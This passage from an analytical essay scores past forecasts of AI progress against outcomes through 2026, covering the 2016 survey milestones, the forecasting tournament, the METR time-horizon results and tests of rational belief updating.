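Levermore (2023) scored the researchers' forecasts for the 32 narrow tasks in the 2016 survey. Respondents had estimated how many years it would take for each task to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. A task counted as feasible once a leading laboratory could do it within a year, so Levermore compared the forecasts for the first 5.5 years with what AI had publicly achieved by February 2023, which allowed one more year for the work. AI Impacts had given each participant a random subset of the questions, so the median for each task comes from only some of the 352 respondents.

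He estimated that the researchers had expected about 9 of the 32 milestones to have arrived, and he judged that 10 had. Their Brier score was 0.21, slightly better than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time.

Each forecast had only three points, so Levermore rounded down to the highest probability whose date had passed, or up to 10% if none had. For example, researchers gave AI a 10% chance of generating video from a photograph within 5 years and a 50% chance within 10, so at 5.5 years he counted the forecast as 10%. Applying his rule to his list of milestones shows where the score comes from:

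| Probability after rounding | Milestones | Arrived | Sum of squared gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 | 5.04 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 | 1.75 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| **All** | **32** | **10** | **6.80** |

Dividing 6.80 by 32 gives 0.21. About 70% of the total comes from six milestones that were reached despite being forecast at 10%: video from a photograph, speech transcription, writing Python code, two kinds of question answering, and explaining moves in a game. Most of these involve language or code, where Levermore thought AI had progressed faster than researchers expected. He thought it had progressed more slowly than they expected in playing games and in robotics.

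Levermore worried that the rounding penalised the researchers unfairly, but it made almost no difference. Interpolating linearly between the three points to get the probability at 5.5 years gives a score of 0.22. Rounding made the researchers look worse on milestones that arrived and better on some that didn't. For instance, Levermore judged that AI still couldn't do phone banking as well as people, and he had counted its probability as 10%, when interpolation gives about 43%.

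To test whether the researchers had been generally too fast or too slow, Levermore changed every date by the same factor and scored the forecasts again:

| Change to every forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times as long | 0.27 |
| 1.2 times as long | 0.25 |
| None | 0.21 |
| 1.2 times as short | 0.24 |
| 1.5 times as short | 0.29 |

(His summary gives 0.26 for the first row.)

The original dates score best, but the differences are small compared with the effect of one judgement about whether AI had met a milestone. Changing a milestone from "not met" to "met" adds 0.025 to the score if its forecast was 10%. Levermore changed two of his judgements after readers objected. He had counted beating the best StarCraft players as met and explaining game play as unmet, and reversing both moved the score from 0.19 to 0.21. He also counted writing a high school essay that earns high marks as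 unmet, because he could find no fully AI-written essay that had done so. Better chatbots appeared within weeks, and counting that milestone as met would have brought the total to 11 and the score to 0.24. His 90% interval for the number of milestones met was 7 to 15.

The wording of a milestone could leave room for dispute. The survey's Python task described a system that receives only a specification of a sorted list and some examples of sorting. A member of AI Impacts argued that language models shouldn't count, since their training data included sorting programs. Levermore thought the restriction applied only to what the system receives during the task.

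The researchers knew something about which milestones would come first, because shuffling their forecasts among the milestones makes the score worse. Levermore shuffled them once and got a much worse score, 0.31, and the average over many shuffles of the rounded forecasts would be about 0.27. But someone who gave every milestone the same 29% chance, roughly the researchers' average, would have scored 0.22. The researchers' forecasts for individual tasks therefore scored almost no better than a good guess at the overall pace would have.

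A reader who had been working on a similar scoring suspected that the 2016 respondents had been lucky, and doubted that they had shown skill even in forecasting the overall pace. In the 2022 survey, researchers still estimated that several milestones were about five years away, but ChatGPT reached them within months. They gave a similar estimate for at least one milestone that AI had clearly already reached.

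### A partial check in 2026

The survey's ten-year forecasts came due in the middle of 2026. By then, the median dates had passed for 28 of the 32 milestones, and the dates for a 90% chance had passed for nine. Under Levermore's rounding rule, researchers had expected about 18 milestones to be reached. There seems to be no newer scoring of the full list, so this check covers only two mathematical milestones from 2016 and one from the 2023 survey.

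| Milestone | Survey | Median date | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam competition | 2016 | 2051 | Met in 2025 |
| Choose and prove theorems that top journals would publish | 2016 | 2066 | Met at least in part |
| Solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | 2023 | 2050 | Met in November 2026 |

The Putnam is a mathematics competition for university students in North America. In November 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, on which the best human entrant scored 90. The 2016 respondents had given a 10% chance of this by 2031, so their forecast for 2025 was below 10%. A forecast below 10% for an event that happens adds more than 0.81 to a Brier score before averaging. Researchers in the 2019 survey gave a much earlier date, which was a change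 in the right direction.

The Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers, dates from 1859 and is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. An AI-assisted proof settled it in November 2026, about three years after the researchers had estimated a median wait of 27. A rough calculation gives a sense of how surprised they should be. If they thought the chance was the same every year, a 27-year median implies that the probability of a solution within 3.1 years was

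$$1-2^{-3.1/27}\approx 8\%$$

The survey did not report this probability, and a respondent who thought an early solution especially unlikely would have given a lower one. A strict grader might also ask how much of the proof came from people.

The same proof is also relevant to the 2016 theorem milestone, because a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is certainly publishable in a top journal. But that milestone also required AI to come up with the theorems, and mathematicians have known this hypothesis for more than 160 years.

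These examples probably make the researchers look worse than a complete scoring would. A milestone with a median date in the 2050s can only have arrived by 2026 if it came early, so checking the famous successes will turn up forecasts that were too late. Other forecasts were too early. Researchers gave AI a 90% chance of beating the best human players of the video game *Angry Birds* by 2022, but Levermore counted this as unmet in 2023, probably because no laboratory had tried very hard. A full scoring would have to include unglamorous tasks like this, folding laundry and assembling LEGO.

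The Millennium Prize result shows that researchers misjudged the order in which AI would master tasks. In 2023 they expected a long-standing mathematical problem to take AI longer than anything else on their list of 39, and they thought AI would need 17 years before it could wire a new house. AI has now solved such a problem, but electricians apparently still wire new houses. The early success in mathematics removes one supposed obstacle to HLMI, but it is little help in forecasting how long the physical tasks will take.

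### Superforecasters and experts in the 2022 tournament

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had resolved. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the probabilities that domain experts and superforecasters gave to what actually happened on four AI questions:

| AI result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
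|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| **Average** | **24.6%** | **9.7%** |

The percentages for the three benchmarks are harder to interpret than the one for the Olympiad. A forecaster predicting a test score spreads probability over many possible scores, so even a good forecast may give the correct range much less than 50%. Comparing the groups is more informative, since both answered the same questions. On average, the experts gave the observed results about two and a half times as much probability as the superforecasters did. Both groups underestimated progress, but the superforecasters underestimated it more.

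The experts may have done better on AI because they understood it better, or because they were more optimistic about technology in general and AI happened to progress quickly. The climate questions give some support to the second explanation. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, where superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. On both questions the experts again expected faster progress than the superforecasters, but this time they were less accurate. However, different experts answered the climate and AI questions, so their optimism may not have had the same cause.

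Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most accurate group in the tournament beat the least accurate by only 0.18 standard deviations, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both groups did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the medians still did not clearly beat extending the trend.

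The Forecasting Research Institute also tested whether forecasters' short-run accuracy was related to their estimates of risk by 2100, and found that all the correlations were close to zero. This weakens the case for choosing between long-range forecasts based on who predicted the last few years best, although the institute tested views on risk and not AGI dates.

The tournament doesn't settle the comparison between surveyed researchers and safety-affiliated forecasters either, because it is unclear how many of its AI experts were safety-affiliated. The next group of questions comes due in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who helped run the 2012–13 survey, will say by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

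In 2019, Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 forecasting questions about AI from Metaculus, and 69 had clearly resolved by June 2023. These forecasts were also too low for benchmark scores, but they were too high for computing hardware and the number of publications. The errors cancelled out, so the forecasts looked unbiased overall. Any score that averages over different kinds of question could hide errors in the same way.

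### Yudkowsky and Christiano on the Olympiad

Yudkowsky and Christiano also gave odds on Olympiad gold during a public argument in late 2021 about whether AI progress would be sudden or gradual. Christiano, who expected gradual progress, settled on 8% for gold by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that AI would be capable of it by then. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard by solving five of the six problems.

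| Forecaster | Forecast made | Chance of gold by 2025 | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | 2021 | at least 16% | at most 0.71 |
| Domain experts | 2022 | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| Christiano | 2021 | 8% | 0.85 |
| Superforecasters | 2022 | 2.3% | 0.95 |

All four thought the event unlikely, so a 50% forecast, with a squared gap of 0.25, would have scored far better than Christiano's, the experts' or the superforecasters'. Yudkowsky scored best of the four, but his 16% was a minimum, so the table gives the worst score he could have earned. Christiano's forecast was almost the same as the domain experts', although they had most of another year of evidence because they could revise theirs until October 2022.

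Yudkowsky gave the event at least twice the probability that Christiano did, so the result favours Yudkowsky's forecast by at least two to one. This is modest evidence about two people's judgement, from a single competition.

Surveyed researchers were never asked about the Olympiad. The closest question they answered was the 2016 milestone about the Putnam, a different competition. Yudkowsky and Christiano had their argument five years later, and the extra information available by then could explain much of the difference between their forecasts and the researchers'. It would therefore be unfair to judge the researchers' Putnam date against theirs.

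### One-year forecasts for 2025

The AI Digest, a site that explains AI progress, invited people to forecast how AI would develop during 2025. It recruited most of the 421 participants through its newsletter and posts on X. In Epoch AI's analysis, the participants look much more like the safety community than like the researchers in the ESPAI surveys. Half expected HLMI by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Most had some experience in AI, but usually no more than five years.

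Their median forecasts on five benchmarks were mostly close:

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast for 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine learning problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing real faults in Python programs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, professional cybersecurity exercises | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
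| FrontierMath, extremely hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecast for FrontierMath was less remarkable than the jump from 2% to 40% suggests. OpenAI's o3 model had already raised the best score to 24%, and some participants knew this when they answered because the organisers updated the reference figures several weeks after the survey opened. On Cybench, forecasters expected a gain of 27 points, but AI gained 47. Some forecasters had thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a test of hacking ability.

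The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models. The median participant gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for acting autonomously, and 30% for helping to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The squared differences between these forecasts and the outcomes average 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% to each, though three questions are too few to judge much about skill. A fourth question had no result because OpenAI dropped the category.

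Forecasts of revenue and public opinion were less accurate. Participants expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, and it reached $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey's outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true one was about $6.4 billion. But even someone who started from the right figure and expected revenue to triple would have predicted only $19.2 billion. Participants overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, when only about 0.6% did.

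A group that was unusually confident about rapid AI progress still underestimated how quickly AI companies' sales would grow. This counts against the idea that people with short timelines overestimate everything about AI. It also counts against treating accurate benchmark forecasts as a sign that the same people can predict economic effects, which Cotra's definition of TAI depends on.

Cotra came third of the 421 participants, and Wildeford came 14th. Her result came five years after the biological anchors report, and forecasting test scores a year ahead requires different skills from estimating how much computation TAI needs. No survey put these 2025 questions to a broad sample of published researchers, so her accuracy can't be compared with theirs.

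### Time horizons at the end of 2026

Several forecasters have predicted METR's time horizons. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the organisation first estimates how long a skilled person takes on each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software. It then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. One way to write the chance that a model completes a task that takes a person time $t$ is

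$$P(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $h$ is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and $\beta$ is how sharply its success falls as tasks get longer. The length at which it succeeds 80% of the time is shorter, $h\times 4^{-1/\beta}$. For GPT-5, the two horizons were 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes, so a forecast means little unless it states the success rate.

On January 14, 2026, Cotra forecast a median 50% horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. The best model at the time had a horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 by the end of the year. In February, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Measured in doublings, that rise was more than half the growth she had expected for the whole year.

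In a post that March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the forecast "much too conservative". The estimate for Opus 4.6 was very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, but the model had solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. Cotra, who had joined METR by then, guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it. She was also unsure what such a number would mean, because people usually split months-long projects into shorter pieces, so an AI that can reliably do two-week tasks might be able to work through much longer projects.

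On November 20, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to a news report, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If that means 40 hours at 50% success, the result is well above Cotra's January median, at her 80th percentile, but far below her March guess of more than 100 hours. With a few weeks of 2026 left, her January forecast seems to have been too low and her March guess too high.

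In April and May, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel forecast the 80% horizon for the end of the year. The median expert expected 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5, up from a best result of 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reported alongside the forecasts that METR had measured 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos on May 8, before the survey closed.

The November news report gives no separate figure for 80% success, but earlier results allow a rough estimate. The 50% horizon was about 5.5 times the 80% horizon for GPT-5, and about eight times for the best results in early 2026. If the 50% horizon is now a 40-hour working week, the 80% horizon would be five to seven hours, or one and a half to two times what the panel expected.

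The panel's error resembles Cotra's in January. Its median has the horizon growing from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months, which implies a doubling time of about seven months, the historical trend. With the four-month doubling time that Kokotajlo was using in April 2026, the horizon would reach 6.4 hours by the end of the year, and with Lifland's four and a half months it would reach 5.5. Neither gave these figures as a forecast for this question, but their doubling times fit the later results better than the panel's median does. This comparison is the closest there is to a common test of safety-affiliated forecasters and a broader group of experts, although the panel also includes economists and policy specialists.

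The panel's forecasts are also hard to reconcile with each other. Experts expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 but did not expect eight hours, barely more than one further doubling, until 2030. They must have either expected progress to slow abruptly or answered the two questions without comparing them.

### AI 2027, first late and then early

A year earlier, safety-affiliated forecasters had made the opposite mistake and predicted progress that was too fast. In the comments on *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a reader took GPT-5's 25-minute horizon as strong evidence against the accelerating trend in *AI 2027*, whose graph showed an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025. The best result was 1.5 hours in April 2026, and the Mythos result in May was still below four. Another reader noted that *AI 2027* projected a SWE-bench Verified score of 85% by the end of August 2025, when the actual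 best was about 75%. The best score at the end of the year was 80.9%.

By November 2026, Lifland and colleagues had calculated from METR's estimates of progress at Anthropic that AI was already speeding up AI research as much as their scenario, *AI 2027*, had predicted for five months later. This is a weaker test than the benchmark scores, because nobody observes the speed-up directly and they were checking their own forecast. If both results are right, *AI 2027* overestimated benchmark scores in 2025 and underestimated how much AI would be helping researchers by late 2026.

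### How much the horizon measurements can settle

Scoring these forecasts assumes that the measured horizons are reliable, and the longest ones are the least certain. In May, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. It has since added longer tasks. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

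The whole difference between the panel's forecast and the estimated result falls within that uncertainty. The forecast still missed, because the panel was predicting the number METR would publish, but the miss is weaker evidence that the panel misjudged what AI can do. The panel's assumption about the speed of improvement is easier to fault, because the doubling time is the more reliable measurement.

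Progress may be uneven even when the doubling time is steady. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with each doubling of human time. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models may have improved quickly over the easier range for reasons that don't apply to longer tasks, so a forecaster who extrapolated from those years could have been right partly by luck.

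The tasks are also tidier than most jobs. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared projected horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own research. At 80% success, horizons estimated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as those on real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. Horizons from the original *AI 2027* scenario were 111 and 114 times as long, respectively. Naam also found that the gap at OpenAI was growing, because its internal horizon rose much more slowly than either projection between June and October 2026. A forecaster could therefore predict METR's next result correctly and still expect AI to take over research work far too soon.

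## Which group moved less after 2020, and what that shows about calibration

Because the resolved forecasts don't show which group was more accurate, people often judge the groups by how far their dates have moved. Up to mid-2022 the surveyed researchers moved less, with their median staying at 2060 while Cotra's went from 2050 to 2040. By late 2023 the researchers' median had moved 13 years, more than Cotra's had. The comparison can't be continued after that because no comparable survey of researchers covers 2025 or 2026.

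The size of a forecast's revision is also poor evidence about calibration. A well-calibrated forecaster may revise a lot or hardly at all, depending on how much new evidence there was, and the published records are too short to distinguish good updating from bad.

### The dates side by side

| Forecaster | Asked | Milestone | Median date | Years remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveyed researchers | 2016 | HLMI | 2061 | 45 |
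| | 2019 | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks | 2060 | 41 |
| | 2022 | HLMI | 2060 | 38 |
| | 2023 | HLMI | 2047 | 24 |
| Surveyed researchers | 2016 | FAOL | 2136 | 120 |
| | 2022 | FAOL | 2164 | 142 |
| | 2023 | FAOL | 2116 | 93 |
| Cotra | 2020 | TAI | 2050 | 30 |
| | August 2022 | TAI, with a lower bar | 2040 | 18 |
| Kokotajlo | November 2020 | "Point of no return" | 2030 | 10 |
| | December 2022 | AGI | 2027 | 4 |
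| | January 2024 | AGI | 2027 | 3 |
| | January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | 5 |
| | April 2026 | AGI | mid-2029 | 3 |
| Lifland | 2021 | TAI | 2060 | 39 |
| | July 2022 | AGI | 2050 | 28 |
| | January 2024 | AGI | 2038 | 14 |
| | April 2025 | AGI | 2031 | 6 |
| | January 2026 | AGI | January 2035 | 9 |
| | April 2026 | AGI | mid-2033 | 7 |

(AGI here is the AI Futures Project's TED-AI. By November 2026 the group's medians were on both sides of the end of 2027.)

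Lifland's and Kokotajlo's forecasts can be compared with the surveyed researchers' over roughly the same periods. Up to mid-2022, Lifland's forecast moved ten years earlier, as Cotra's did, while the researchers' didn't move. Between mid-2022 and January 2024, the researchers' forecast moved 13 years earlier and Lifland's moved 12. Kokotajlo's had already reached 2027 by the end of 2022 and stayed there.

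Someone whose median is ten years away can't move it 13 years earlier, so it is fairer to compare the percentage cut in the remaining wait. In August 2022, Cotra's date moved from 2050 to 2040, which cut the wait from 28 years to 18, or by 36%. In 2023, the researchers' date moved from 2060 to 2047, which cut the wait from 37 years to 24, or by 35%. By this measure, the researchers made nearly the same revision as Cotra, 14 months later. Lifland's wait fell by 46% between 2022 and 2024, and Kokotajlo's three-year move from 2030 to 2027 cut his by about 40%.

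The near-perfect match between Cotra and the researchers is partly luck. Cotra had adopted a less demanding definition of TAI. If that accounted for three of the ten years by which her forecast moved, the change under a constant definition would be 25% rather than 36%.

Between the earlier and later forecasts for 2050, Cotra's probability of TAI rose from 50% to 60%, and the researchers' probability of HLMI rose from 40% to a little over 50%. Both curves climbed by roughly one percentage point a year around the median, so a ten-point rise brought the median forward by ten years or slightly more. On a steeper curve, the same rise might have moved it by only two or three years. Forecasters who are very unsure about the date will therefore seem to change their minds more than confident ones, even when the evidence affects them equally.

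Cotra clearly revised her forecast for nearer years more than the researchers did. Her chance of TAI by 2036 rose by 20 percentage points, while the year by which the researchers gave a 10% chance moved only from 2029 to 2027.

Before 2023, the researchers' forecasts also look steady only if we use the dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The dates for full automation of labor (FAOL) that Grace and colleagues report moved 28 years later and then 48 years earlier, so the same researchers would look erratic by that measure.

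Since 2023, detailed evidence of changing forecasts has been available only for the safety analysts. Lifland's median moved another seven years earlier by April 2025, then later, then earlier again. AI Impacts says its 2024 survey round also showed earlier dates, but those respondents answered before the models of 2025 and 2026 existed. Nobody can calculate how far researchers' forecasts have moved since then, or whether they also moved later during 2025, until the HLMI question is asked again with the same wording and the same method of combining answers. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel can't replace that survey because it mixes professions and uses a different definition.

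### Why the expected change is zero

A forecaster who is certain that next year's evidence will raise a forecast of 15% to 35% should already say 35%. A rational forecast is an average over what the forecaster might come to believe:

$$p=\sum_i P(\text{evidence}_i)\,p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the forecaster would give after seeing evidence $i$. If there is a one-in-four chance of impressive results that would raise the forecast to 35%, then unimpressive results must lower it to about 8%, because

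$$\tfrac14\times 35\%+\tfrac34\times 8.3\%=15\%$$

Forecasters should expect to revise their forecasts, but the possible revisions, weighted by their probability, should average zero. Someone who would raise a forecast after a breakthrough but leave it unchanged after a dull year breaks this rule.

The rule applies to the probability of a fixed event by a fixed year, not to median dates. In the earlier example, a person who believes that each year brings a 2% chance of a breakthrough starts with an 18.3% probability of one within a ten-year deadline. After a year without a breakthrough, that probability drops to 16.6%. This drop is predictable if nothing happens, but it is balanced by the 2% chance that the probability jumps to 100%. The person's median date still moves a year later with each year that passes without a breakthrough.

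A forecaster who learns only that AGI hasn't arrived yet should slowly move their forecast later. Both groups moved theirs earlier, so they must have learned something else or corrected a mistake.

### Movement and uncertainty

The economists Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turned the zero-change rule into a test that works without knowing what evidence the forecaster saw. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in a probability, and uncertainty as $p(1-p)$, which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a single change from $p$ to $q$, subtracting the fall in uncertainty from the movement gives

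$$(q-p)^2-\big[p(1-p)-q(1-q)\big]=(2p-1)(p-q)$$

The expected value of $p-q$ is zero for a rational forecaster, so the expected value of the whole expression is zero too. On average, squared movement therefore equals the reduction in uncertainty. If the forecaster follows a question until the answer is known, no uncertainty is left, and the expected total movement is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the starting probability.

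Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with someone who watches two coin tosses and wants to know whether both will be heads.

| Tosses | Probability of two heads | Squared movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25% → 50% → 100% | 5/16 |
| Heads, tails | 25% → 50% → 0% | 5/16 |
| Tails, then either result | 25% → 0% → 0% | 1/16 |

Half of all cases start with heads and half with tails, so the average movement is 3/16, which equals 0.25 × 0.75. No individual case has a movement of 3/16, even though the person updates perfectly every time.

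Cotra raised her forecast for 2036 from 15% to 35%, a squared movement of $0.20^2=0.04$. Her uncertainty rose by 0.10, from 0.1275 to 0.2275. On average, movement should come with a decrease in uncertainty, so the excess movement is $0.04+0.10=0.14$.

Even a rational forecaster can have a positive excess on a single revision. In the example above, the forecaster has a one-in-four chance of moving from 15% to 35%, with an excess of 0.14, and a three-in-four chance of falling to 8.3%, with an excess of about −0.047. Weighted by probability, these average to zero. The excess is positive whenever a forecast moves towards 50% and negative whenever it moves away, so its sign on a single revision shows only the direction of the move.

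A move like Cotra's need not be rare. A rational forecaster who starts at 15% can have up to a 43% chance (15 divided by 35) of reaching 35% at some point. If the chance were higher, the average later forecast would exceed 15%.

A single series of forecasts would have to move far more than Cotra's did to reject the hypothesis that the forecaster is rational. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a rational forecaster who starts at 50% has at most a 5% chance of total movement above 2.69. They suspect that the true threshold is nearer 1.3. For a question that starts at 15%, their formula gives a proven threshold of about 1.95, and Cotra would have had to make about 49 revisions of the same size to reach it.

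There is no corresponding threshold for too little movement. If a candidate will win an election unless they commit a gaffe, each quiet day raises the probability of a win by a tiny amount. If the gaffe never comes, the squared changes add up to almost nothing, and someone who saw only the forecast might think the forecaster was ignoring new information. The researchers' flat record before 2023 therefore can't be rejected as irrational on these grounds either.

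Median dates are even harder to test. Augenblick and Rabin show that any sequence of expected values, however wild, could be normal for a rational person if we don't know how uncertain that person was. Medians have the same problem because dates, unlike probabilities, have no fixed scale. If someone's uncertainty about the date has a standard deviation of 30 years, squared changes in their expected date should add up to about 900 by the time the date is known. A ten-year move contributes 100 and a 13-year move 169. Both are unremarkable for a forecaster that uncertain, but either would be very surprising from one with a standard deviation of five years.

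The test becomes useful with many questions. Augenblick and Rabin recommend it only when their total movement is at least three. A question that starts at 15% contributes 0.1275 on average, so the test would need about 24 such questions, reasonably independent and followed to resolution. The published AGI forecasts include far fewer.

Short-run questions could supply some of the missing data. When Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events, movement was 20% higher than the reduction in uncertainty. People who moved a lot on one event tended to move a lot on others. Researchers could check whether the AI forecasters who revise most often also do so on questions that resolve within months.

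### Were the researchers steady or not looking?

On a favourable reading, researchers changed their forecasts little between 2016 and 2022 because their view was reasonable and they saw little reason to change it. About as many narrow milestones had arrived by early 2023 as they had expected, which gives this reading some support. Six years without HLMI would also have pushed their forecast later by itself, so keeping the date at 2060 meant they had become a little more optimistic.

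The less favourable reading is that most of the surveyed researchers hadn't thought much about the question until ChatGPT came out. Their 2019 answers fit this reading, because their dates for narrow milestones had no correlation with their dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

The movement test can't detect this kind of inattention. Someone who ignores a piece of evidence updates like someone who never received it, and both can satisfy the equation. Augenblick and Rabin accept that a rational person may miss a signal, "but maybe not glaring evidence". A forecaster who looks at the field once every six years could be perfectly calibrated, but by year five their latest forecast would be too out of date to be useful.

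Inattention seems the better explanation of the flat HLMI date, but the change to 2047 wasn't necessarily an improvement. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found, in an experiment and in betting and financial markets, that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. Researchers may have made both mistakes. The early results from scaling language models were strong evidence about where the method was going, but they barely changed the survey date. ChatGPT's popularity was weaker evidence, because the underlying model was only modestly better than its predecessors, and it may have changed the date too much. But GPT-4, a real advance, also came out between the surveys, and their results can't be used to separate its effect from that of ChatGPT's popularity.

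A more basic difficulty is that the researchers' record combines different people's forecasts, because AI Impacts surveys new people each time. The zero-change rule doesn't apply to the difference between one person's forecast in 2022 and another person's in 2023. Errors in measuring beliefs also add movement that doesn't reflect any change in belief. In Augenblick and Rabin's model, an error with a standard deviation of five percentage points adds 0.005 to the expected excess at every step. The researchers' change from 40% to about 50% for 2050 has a total excess of about 0.02, so an error of that size could account for a quarter of it.

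The direction of the 2023 shift is more certain than its size. Half of the 2023 sample answered a version of the question that tends to produce later dates, and even that half put HLMI 34 years away, compared with 37 years for the whole 2022 sample.

### Were the safety forecasters responsive or correcting errors?

Most of Cotra's reasons for her ten-year move came from rethinking the 2020 argument, so the move was mostly a correction. The Augenblick–Rabin theorem assumes that forecasters have already drawn every conclusion from what they know, which no real person has done. But the correction means the 2020 probabilities were not as good as the information available in 2020 allowed.

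The revision was also incomplete because it left out the rate of algorithmic progress, which Astral Codex Ten later blamed for most of the error. That omission makes the revision look more like an underreaction than an overreaction.

Lifland's median moved from 2060 to 2050, then to 2038 and then to 2031, each time by at least seven years. If every revision were equally likely to go either way, three in the same direction would happen by chance a quarter of the time, which would make this weak evidence of poor calibration. But the zero-change rule also allows many small moves one way to be balanced by rare large moves the other way. For an event that hasn't happened yet, the small, frequent moves should normally be towards later dates, so a run of large moves towards earlier dates is more surprising than a run of coin tosses landing the same way.

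Unexpectedly fast AI progress does not by itself excuse repeated revisions toward earlier dates. A forecaster surprised by the pace should raise their estimate of it, so that continued progress at that pace is no longer surprising. If they are surprised again, either progress accelerated further or their first revision was too small. This counts against the researchers as well, because their HLMI date moved slightly earlier by 2022, much earlier by 2023, and apparently earlier again in 2024.

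The safety forecasters moved their dates later and then earlier over 2025 and 2026, which makes it harder to accuse them of drifting in one direction. The AI Futures Project introduced its April update with "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!"

But repeated reversals can also count against a forecaster. Suppose a forecaster's probability of AGI by some fixed year goes from 50% to 35%, then to 45%, then to 65%. The squared movement is 0.0725, while uncertainty has fallen by only 0.0225, so the excess is 0.05. One such path proves nothing, but a forecaster with dozens like it would be reacting to noise.

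The AI Futures Project seems to understand the principle. When a reader asked, after the AI Futures Model came out, whether uncertainty about coding automation should fall over the coming year, a member replied that it should on average, "or else we're messing something up", but that it could easily rise, especially if the milestone began to look further away. Another reader trusted the forecasts less because they had apparently shifted from 2027 to 2031, but was comparing the mode (the most likely year) of the old forecast with the new model's output, as several newspapers had.

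In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues reported that their dates had hardly changed and that better methods had made them "somewhat more confident". By November, less than three months later, they had accepted an estimate of AI-driven acceleration that had a probability below 4% even in their most aggressive forecast. Outcomes that calibrated forecasters give a 4% chance do happen about one time in 25, and the estimate itself could be wrong. Still, the group became more confident just before the year's biggest surprise, which is what we would expect from overconfident forecasters.

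The November revision may have been an overreaction. Mowshowitz worried that some people were "taking this too far too fast". Tadepalli called the updates "suspiciously asymmetric" and pointed to contrary evidence. In informal polls at Anthropic, staff had reported that AI made their work up to 12 times faster. Tadepalli calculated that if the speed-up were even sevenfold, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers about such trades, the median answer was 40% of headcount, which under the same assumptions implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times.

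OpenAI is a different company, and a person who says they would give up 40% of their colleagues is also guessing. But anyone who moved their forecast earlier because of the Anthropic polls should have moved it at least slightly later after seeing OpenAI's answers. A forecaster who updates on only one of them will tend to drift in one direction, even if each step feels reasonable.

### Forecasters who share a model

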